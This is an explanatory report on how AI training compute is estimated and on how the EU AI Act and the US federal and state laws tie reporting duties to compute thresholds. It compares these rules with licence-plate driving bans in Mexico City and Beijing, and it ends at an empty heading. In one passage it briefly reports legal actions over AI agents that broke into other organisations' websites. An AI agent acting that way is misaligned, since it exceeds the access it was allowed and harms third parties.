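# Reporting large AI training runs: observable markers and the incentives to comply

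## What is a large training run, and what can stand in for its size?

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model or trains an existing one further. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Several governments have attached duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computing, usually starting with a duty to tell an authority that such a model exists or is on its way. But no authority can watch the computing, so officials depend on what the developer declares and on signs that other people can see, such as a new data centre, its electricity supply, large orders of chips, or the knowledge of staff. Whether officials can enforce a reporting duty with this evidence is partly a technical question and partly an old problem of regulation. With driving bans, pollution inspections and taxes, authorities also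 tied rules to something visible, and some people found ways round them.

### Counting a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts those numbers. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (roughly a word fragment) in a text, and training shifts its parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting the next token. In post-training, the developers tune it to follow instructions, match human preferences and do better at particular tasks such as coding.

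A training run consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition of numbers with a fractional part. Each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number over the whole run is the model's training compute. FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The total does not depend on how the developer arranged the work. A thousand chips running for ten weeks perform as many operations as ten thousand chips running for one week, if they run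 equally efficiently.

There is also a way to reach the total without looking at any chips. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The derivation comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so four more. That gives six operations per parameter per token. The formula leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues treat as minor for large models.

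Meta published both inputs for the largest Llama 3.1 model, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the Llama Team reports for pre-training. This is almost fifty times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Researchers still use the formula, but they adjust it for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore differ a good deal in training compute.

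Deciding what to count in the total is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent and at most about 14 per cent, except for a small robotics model. Other companies also often fine-tune a model later, many times over, so a rule that counted fine-tuning would require repeated re-measurement. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with listed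 exceptions.

Heim and Koessler's position was easier to defend in 2024, when post-training was cheap, than it is now that developers spend heavily on it. Neither approach counts all of a laboratory's computing. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users. A developer can therefore run many chips at full load for a year and truthfully declare a training run that used only a fraction of that computing.

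### Thresholds and markers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and the Llama model above used almost four times that much. An observable marker is a feature that someone other than the regulated party can see and that a rule, or its enforcement, relies on. How much an authority can rely on a marker depends on who controls it.

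A declared figure is the weakest in this respect, because the developer holds the token counts, parameter counts and chip logs, and so controls the figure entirely. Others cannot see how it was calculated unless the developer publishes the inputs, as Meta did, and that has become rare. Among companies making models specialised in step-by-step reasoning, Erben and colleagues found only the Chinese firm DeepSeek willing to share detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Even an honest figure is approximate. The Commission lets providers either track their chip use or calculate from the model's architecture, within an error margin of 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For a declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows anything from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25.

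A road authority issues a car's number plate and a manufacturer issues a chip's serial number, but the owner controls the car or chip and can sell it, move it or buy another. These identifiers are useful only to someone who keeps a register of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists an international registry of AI chips among possible policies. Such a registry could show who owns a chip, but not what the chip has computed.

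Heat, power draw and a very large building are physical by-products of running the hardware, so they exist without anyone issuing or declaring them. The operator controls the site but can shrink or disguise them only at a cost. The electricity company knows the load, and anyone with a satellite image can see the roof. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, the class of site they associate with training GPT-4. Underground data centres exist, but as of early 2024 nobody had demonstrated one for an AI supercomputer.

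Identifiers and by-products are harder to fake than a declaration, but they indicate computing capacity, in FLOP/s, while the legal threshold is set in total FLOP. Only the developer can see that total directly. A hall full of busy chips might be training one model above the threshold, training ten below it, or answering customers' questions.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted a measure that is available early. Developers must set aside hardware well before training a large model, so according to recital 112 of the EU Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers are able to know whether their model will meet the threshold before its training is complete. Developers choose N and D when they design the model, so they can calculate the formula's result before training starts. Scores on ability tests are available only once there is a model to test,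 and the number of users only after release.

The other attraction of compute is that large amounts of it require scarce equipment. Chips are physical objects whose capacity two people cannot use at once, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and impossible to control once published. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip supply chain that depends on very few firms at some stages. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Large runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures are optimistic and exclude staff and experiments, but they suggest why a threshold in this range spares universities and most small companies.

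Compute matters here because it is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which describe the regular relation between the resources of a run and the model's prediction error, called loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But they predict a model's error in guessing text, not the harm that legislators care about.

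### Compute as a proxy for danger

A proxy is something measured in place of what the regulator cares about. Heim and Koessler reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Critics challenge each link. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer with an obvious interest in the matter, points out that better data, better architectures and improvements after pre-training that need little compute all raise ability without a matching rise in compute. It adds that a model's danger also depends on where people deploy it and with what safeguards. Among its examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters.

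That comparison is weaker than it looks because it considers only parameters, while a threshold depends on parameters times tokens. Meta's team trained its small models for much longer than the scaling laws would recommend, so the gap in compute was narrower than the gap in size. Stronger evidence comes from how algorithms improve over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23, less than the 6ND estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm and whose essay supplied much of the company's case, concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail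 to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Defenders of the threshold mostly accept the critics' facts but not their conclusion. They think the threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what their developers must do. Heim and Koessler compare it with American environmental practice, where a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, adds that a rule without any threshold would require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. The Commission takes a similar position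 in its guidelines, which call compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but keep it as the most suitable measure for now, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports.

The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to file a notification and run some tests. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. A partial answer is that the threshold is meant to catch a capability when it first appears, which has tended to happen in the most expensive models, while other rules handle its later spread. Recital 111, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, also lets the Commission designate a model individually if its capabilities match those of the models the threshold captures. But an official must first learn that such a model exists,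 and the threshold doesn't help with that.

Much depends on whether the strongest models continue to be those trained with the most compute, and in 2025 a prominent model broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, although GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. The change came from post-training, which until about September 2024 used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training in most language models. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training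 achieves what once required $200 million and $2 million.

The figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training was growing fast enough to soon make up a large share of the total. A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would still have placed the weaker model above the stronger one. This is harmless if both exceed the threshold, but it is a problem for Erben and colleagues' proposal to use compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. They acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

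More recent work raises a problem that adjusting the training total cannot fix. A finished model often gives better answers when it uses more computation on each one, but this inference compute (the computation used to run a model rather than train it) does not change the training total. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a study of rules for inference, finds that every existing threshold regime uses training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. The essay in Transformer suggests that regulators could count inference as well. Compute would then lose much of its advantage as a measure, because inference happens mostly after release, in amounts that depend on the users, and a single copy of a model can run on so little hardware that Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect.

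## Which laws require a report, and what does silence cost?

A compute threshold works as a filter only if an authority learns which models exceed it. Of the main European and American laws in force at the end of 2026, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell an authority about a particular model because of its training compute. The laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on the companies that develop such models, requiring safety plans and reports of serious incidents. New York also requires registration from January 2027. A 2023 US presidential order went further than any of these laws because it covered planned training runs and the clusters they would run on. (A cluster is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one run.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had finished the reporting rule.

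### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by Harned from the law firm Fenwick, describes the order's two main thresholds. One applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The other applied to clusters in a single data centre with network links of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

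Under section 4.2, companies had to tell the federal government about any current or planned training of such a model and how they were protecting it against intrusion and theft. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above the second threshold had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not it was training anything.

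The hardware threshold was so high that a cluster would need about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips to reach it. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in less than twelve days. A cluster a third as fast, working at 40 per cent of its maximum, would need about 87 days, which is a normal length for a large run. A developer could therefore exceed the model threshold on hardware that nobody had to report, and the authority would depend on the developer to declare the run.

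In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. American companies would have notified its Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. The rule would also have covered clusters, though it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. After each notice, the bureau would have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

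The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds information it requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, a prison term of up to one year, or both. A run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the fine is negligible. The prison term is more serious because a person, rather than the company, would have to serve it.

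This was never tested. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, which removed the instruction behind the proposal.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with those capabilities is classed as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole Union. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds this compute threshold but not the American one.

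Article 52 gives the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers can work this out in advance, so on a plain reading the deadline can fall before training has finished. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. That makes it the closest thing in current law to a report of a training run, although it is about the model.

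A provider may contest the classification, but only in the notification itself, with well-supported arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the classification stands. A company therefore cannot decide privately that its model is harmless and stay silent. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider should have reported, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk. It can also designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose model is designated on those grounds may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

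Once a model is classified, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Providers below the threshold have lighter duties, but all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and supply it to the authorities, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Annex XI of the Act, that documentation includes the compute used for training. The Commission can therefore obtain a figure from a provider who claims to have stayed just under 10^25, but only if an official asks for it. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they carry systemic risk, so if one is wrongly judged to be below the threshold, its provider also avoids the documentation requirement.

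Harned points out that the Act is also limited to what a company places on the market or puts into service in the Union. A developer outside Europe that trains a model and keeps it for its own use may therefore have no obligations to the Commission, however much compute the run took.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to notify up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Mondaq notes that the actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a provider that notifies a month late should be fined far less than one that never does.

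### Enforcement in Brussels since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers who broke them risked no fine for the first year. The Commission gained its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose penalties only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, uses these powers.

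Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and other information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the Union. Mondaq also describes inspections of company premises and interviews with staff, but only for certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. For the models themselves, the office relies on the information it is given and on tests. Tests can show what a model does, but they're a poor way to learn how many operations went into training it.

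When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, covering policy and research support as well as supervision. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now also supports the office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

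The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely right, because his firm represents model providers and saw the process firsthand, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring models after release. Recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. According to Mondaq's description, neither set included questions about whether a provider had given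 notice of its models or how much compute it had used.

The requests about training data come closest to a case against a company for failing to report. That omission was easy to spot because the Act requires a public summary, and anyone can check whether a company has published one. A notification under Article 52 goes to the Commission, and an official who has no reason to think that a model passed 10^25 FLOP would not know that one was missing.

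Silence becomes riskier once an official requests information about a general-purpose model, because ignoring the request or answering it misleadingly carries the same maximum fine as the original infringement. A provider that failed to notify and is then asked about training compute must either admit the omission or commit a second infringement.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other organisations, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own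 declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

Whether the Commission uses its largest fines depends partly on politics. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaign groups had called for early and active use of the powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who was among them, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. But when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. If the Commission expects retaliation, it has a reason to hesitate before fining a provider for a missing form, particularly if the model has done no harm.

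### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the two laws use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started training one. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

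The New York Act does not require a company to tell the state that a training run has begun, how large it is or where it is taking place. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold, but this only determines which rules apply to the company.

The first document about a particular model is normally the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish on its website when or before it releases the model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not have to state training compute. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by outcomes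 such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. In New York they have 72 hours after they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, and in California they have 15 days. An incident report can reveal a model the authority did not know about, but only after something has gone wrong.

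Another duty can apply before a model is released. Large developers in both states must send the authority summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. In New York the deadline is 30 days after the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An official may well learn of an unreleased model from these confidential summaries, so Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* goes slightly too far in treating such models as a gap in the Act. The gap does remain during training, since a model must exist before anybody can use it internally.

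#### New York's register

Of the two, only New York also has a register. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially. Another training run does not change any of this information, so a company can train several models above the threshold under one filing.

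A company that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. Over a full year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The Act's general penalties may also apply. When a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work against companies that fail to register. Enforcement is also less clear because the daily penalty provision refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

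One practical strength of registration is that the state must publish the list of companies that have filed, so outsiders can check it against the developers they know. A company with famous products and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue would find the register hard to evade, and would gain little from evading it, because companies disclose so little on the form.

A developer with revenues below $500 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. But the Act's general penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that does neither faces no fine under them. California's penalty, up to $1 million per violation, has the same restriction. Few companies with revenues that low can afford such a run today, but a new laboratory with enough investment and no customers could.

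New York could close part of the gap without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, and the office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. As written, these provisions would let the office ask for a compute figure or notice of a planned run, though a company might argue that this goes beyond the Act's purpose.

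#### Dates, staff and the Illinois audit

Accounts of the New York Act differ on when it starts and whom it covers, mostly because the legislature changed it after the governor signed it. The December 2025 version set its threshold for developers by compute cost and was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The amendment Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced these terms with the revenue test and a start date of 1 January 2027. The final version also lowered the penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The legal duty to be registered begins in January 2027. Some reports, including WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, say registration starts in November 2026, which is when the state opened its registration portal.

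The authorities are still recruiting. WRFA reported in September that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which will administer the Act, had just announced its first full-time hire, although Department of Financial Services staff were already working on it. The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced models, but Engadget reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

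Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements resemble California's, and it adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could in principle notice that a company had misjudged whether its model passed the threshold, but a company that wrongly believes the law doesn't apply to it has no reason to hire one.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

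The state laws may not last in their present form. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

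An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and New York went on preparing for January 2027. Its Act lets the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident report in place of its own, as long as the state receives a copy. Congress could still pass a law that displaces the state duties or adds the report of training runs that they lack. According to Crowell & Moring, the November 2026 elections brought in majorities that had promised federal action on AI.

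Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes suits over harmful chatbot conversations, and actions filed or under consideration over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' websites. In these cases, state attorneys general have generally relied on older consumer protection law, and the complaint is about harm, not a missing report. New York's registration duty is untested because nobody can break it before January 2027. In Brussels, the published requests concern training data and safety. A developer deciding whether to notify regulators of a model therefore knows how large the fine could be, but has very little evidence of how likely it is.

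| Law | Status | Trigger | What the developer must report | What backs the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, with the proposed Commerce rule | Revoked 20 January 2025; rule not final | Model above 10^26 FLOP; cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s | Current and planned training runs, and clusters; quarterly under the proposal | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Model above 10^25 FLOP | The model, to the Commission, within two weeks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
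| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Incidents within 15 days, risk summaries, published frameworks and release reports; no notice of a run | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Company registration, incidents within 72 hours, risk summaries, published frameworks and release reports; no notice of a run | $1,000 a day for not registering; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other failures by large developers |
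| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Safety frameworks and incidents, much as in California | Independent compliance audits |

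## When do people obey a rule tied to something everyone can see?

Authorities have only begun to enforce reporting duties on AI developers, so there is little evidence of how developers respond to them. Drivers, however, have been subject to a rule with a visible marker for decades. In Mexico City, Beijing, Delhi, Bogotá and at least ten other large cities, the last digit of a car's number plate has determined the days its owner may not drive it. Any police officer who knows the date can spot an offender at a glance. Buenos Aires tried the idea first, and it spread partly because it seemed to burden every driver equally, according to Environment for Development's *License plate–based driving restrictions programs make sense in some cities*, an overview from a network of environmental economists. The bans worked in some cities and not in others, and disobedience explains only part of the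 difference.

### Mexico City's day without a car

Mexico City introduced its driving ban, Hoy No Circula (roughly "today it doesn't run"), in 1989. It keeps most cars off the road from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. on one weekday each week, determined by the last digit of the licence plate. Cars with plates ending in 5 or 6, for example, are banned on Mondays. The ban initially covered 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 each weekday, and exempted taxis, according to Resources for the Future's *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*. Later versions added a coloured sticker for each pair of digits, which makes offenders even easier to spot. If traffic police catch a car on the wrong day, they impose a fine and have the car towed and impounded at the owner's expense, according to the travel guide Mexperience's *Mexico's Hoy No Circula vehicle driving restrictions*.

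Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, looked for a break in the hourly readings of the city's pollution monitors when the ban began. Although the ban was supposed to keep a fifth of the cars off the road, he found no evidence of an improvement for any pollutant, however he set up the comparison. Pollution late at night and at weekends rose relative to weekdays, as one would expect if drivers moved trips to hours the ban didn't cover, but weekday levels did not change. Bus ridership fell, and the number of vehicles in circulation rose.

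Davis does not attribute the result to drivers ignoring the ban, though that would be the obvious explanation. He describes the penalties and monitoring as high but, as Viard and Fu (2011) point out in *The Effect of Beijing's Driving Restrictions on Pollution and Economic Activity*, offers no direct evidence on compliance. Other evaluations of the Mexican ban also assumed general compliance, according to *Case Study III*, a book chapter on the city's car bans. Pollution readings alone can't show whether drivers broke the ban or obeyed it and found another way to travel by car.

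Eskeland and Feyzioglu (1997), in *Rationing Can Backfire*, had already proposed that households could get around the ban by buying a second car. Under the ban, each car was in effect a permit to drive on four weekdays out of five. A household that bought a second car with a different day off could drive every weekday and use both cars on three of them. This gave it eight car-days a week, compared with five before the ban. They concluded that the ban had increased total driving because some households bought and used a second car. They thought that older cars, congestion and extra weekend trips might also have contributed.

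Part of their case is that fuel consumption rose after the ban. This is weak evidence, because the ban began just as the economy was recovering, and people with more money buy more cars and petrol with or without a ban. A graph in *Case Study III* shows that petrol use grew at different rates during the recession of 1984 to 1988 and the expansion of 1989 to 1993. Viard and Fu make the same objection to an earlier version of the paper, which did not control for the trend before 1989.

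### Do second cars defeat the bans?

The second car nevertheless became the standard explanation of why plate bans fail. Kreindler (2016) points out that this explanation combines the claim that some drivers buy another car to get round the ban with the claim that these purchases make the ban useless. Even if drivers do buy second cars, the ban could still remove more cars from the road than the purchases add. Kreindler found no reliable evidence even for the purchases, and notes that Eskeland and Feyzioglu's own model of car ownership could not reproduce a considerable effect.

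A later review reached a similar view. Of the 235 papers it found that mention plate-based bans, 145 repeat the second-car explanation. Only nine tested it, usually as a side question, and none found strong evidence that second cars weaken the bans much. In one comparison from Mexico City, households with a restricted car were no more likely to own a second one than similar households whose car was exempt. Only about 1.2 per cent of the city's households had two cars that were both likely to fall under the ban. The ban also gives some people a reason not to own a car, since a car they can't drive one day a week is worth less to them.

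This weakens the explanation, but not Davis's finding that the ban failed to clean the air. The review found that studies of Mexico City, unlike those of other places, consistently report no reduction in pollution or driving. Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air* reports that the city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, expecting to cut pollution by about 15 per cent, and that a study again found little sign of improvement.

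Drivers had easier options than buying a car. Most restricted cars in Mexico City are in use on only two or three weekdays, so an owner can often move a trip to another day without much trouble. Taxis were plentiful, about one for every hundred residents, but they were among the dirtiest vehicles in the city, so someone who took one on the banned day obeyed the rule without making the air cleaner. Newer, cleaner cars later became exempt from the weekly ban, and by 2017 the exemption covered about two-thirds of private cars in the metropolitan area. It depends on an emissions test, which gives drivers of old cars a reason to bribe the tester.

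Timing can also help distinguish disobedience from lawful adaptation. Drivers can cheat from the first day of a ban, but they need time to replace a car or rearrange a working week. An early improvement that later disappears therefore looks more like adaptation. Environment for Development lists a 2013 study by Gallego and colleagues that found this pattern in Mexico City, where carbon monoxide fell in the short run but not in the long run. However, Davis found no improvement even at the start, and the longer a comparison runs after a ban begins, the more other changes in the city can distort it.

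### Two measurements from Beijing

Two studies have tried to measure compliance directly in Beijing, unlike in Mexico City, but their results conflict. Beijing banned cars on alternate days for the 2008 Olympics and then on one weekday a week. By 2010 the ban applied from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. inside the 5th Ring Road, which circles the urban core. The city used about five thousand police officers and 2,215 cameras to detect offenders. According to Viard and Fu, a driver's first offence in a year cost about 595 yuan ($90), including the loss of several fee waivers, and each later offence cost 100 yuan ($15).

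Wang, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Will a Driving Restriction Policy Reduce Car Trips?*, used trip diaries from the Beijing Transportation Research Center, which interviewed people from 46,900 households at home in September and October 2010 and recorded their travel on a single day. The researchers took the simple round trips, those with one destination and one purpose, and matched each car's plate with the digits banned that day. The ban applied to 730 of the cars, and the owners of 349 of them (47.8 per cent) drove inside the ring road during the banned hours anyway.

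Offenders were slightly younger than those who obeyed, and the likelihood of breaking the ban peaked at about age 38. Resources for the Future's summary of the study describes offenders as mostly male and better paid, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. The kind of trip mattered more. The odds of breaking the ban were about 2.2 times higher in the rush hour, when trips to work are hardest to reschedule and buses and trains are fullest. Drivers also broke it more often to meet friends or give someone a lift than to go shopping.

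Offenders were also travelling to places farther from Tiananmen Square, 9.5 kilometres away on average against 8.2 for those who obeyed. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because outlying areas have poorer public transport and fewer cameras and patrols. Their results fit weaker enforcement better than poorer transport, because neither the distance to a subway station nor the number of nearby bus stops made a significant difference to who broke the ban.

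Viard and Fu used parking records instead of diaries. The police require every parking garage in Beijing to record each car's plate and entry time, although garages don't have to report offenders. Viard and Fu obtained the records from 27 June to 3 July 2010 for a garage under a shopping mall and office tower inside the 4th Ring Road. Some final digits are more common than others because drivers can pay to choose their number. Many want a 9, which they consider lucky, and few want a 4, which they consider unlucky. Viard and Fu therefore used the 5,975 entries from the weekend, when no ban applied, to establish how common each digit was.

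Cars with banned plate digits almost disappeared. Two digits were banned each weekday, and for eight of the ten, the share of banned cars was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two had shares of 2.7 and 2.4 per cent. Among drivers with monthly passes, mostly people who worked in the building, the share was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all ten digits. Viard and Fu also found little sign that drivers were coming on other days or outside the banned hours instead.

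### Why the two counts differ

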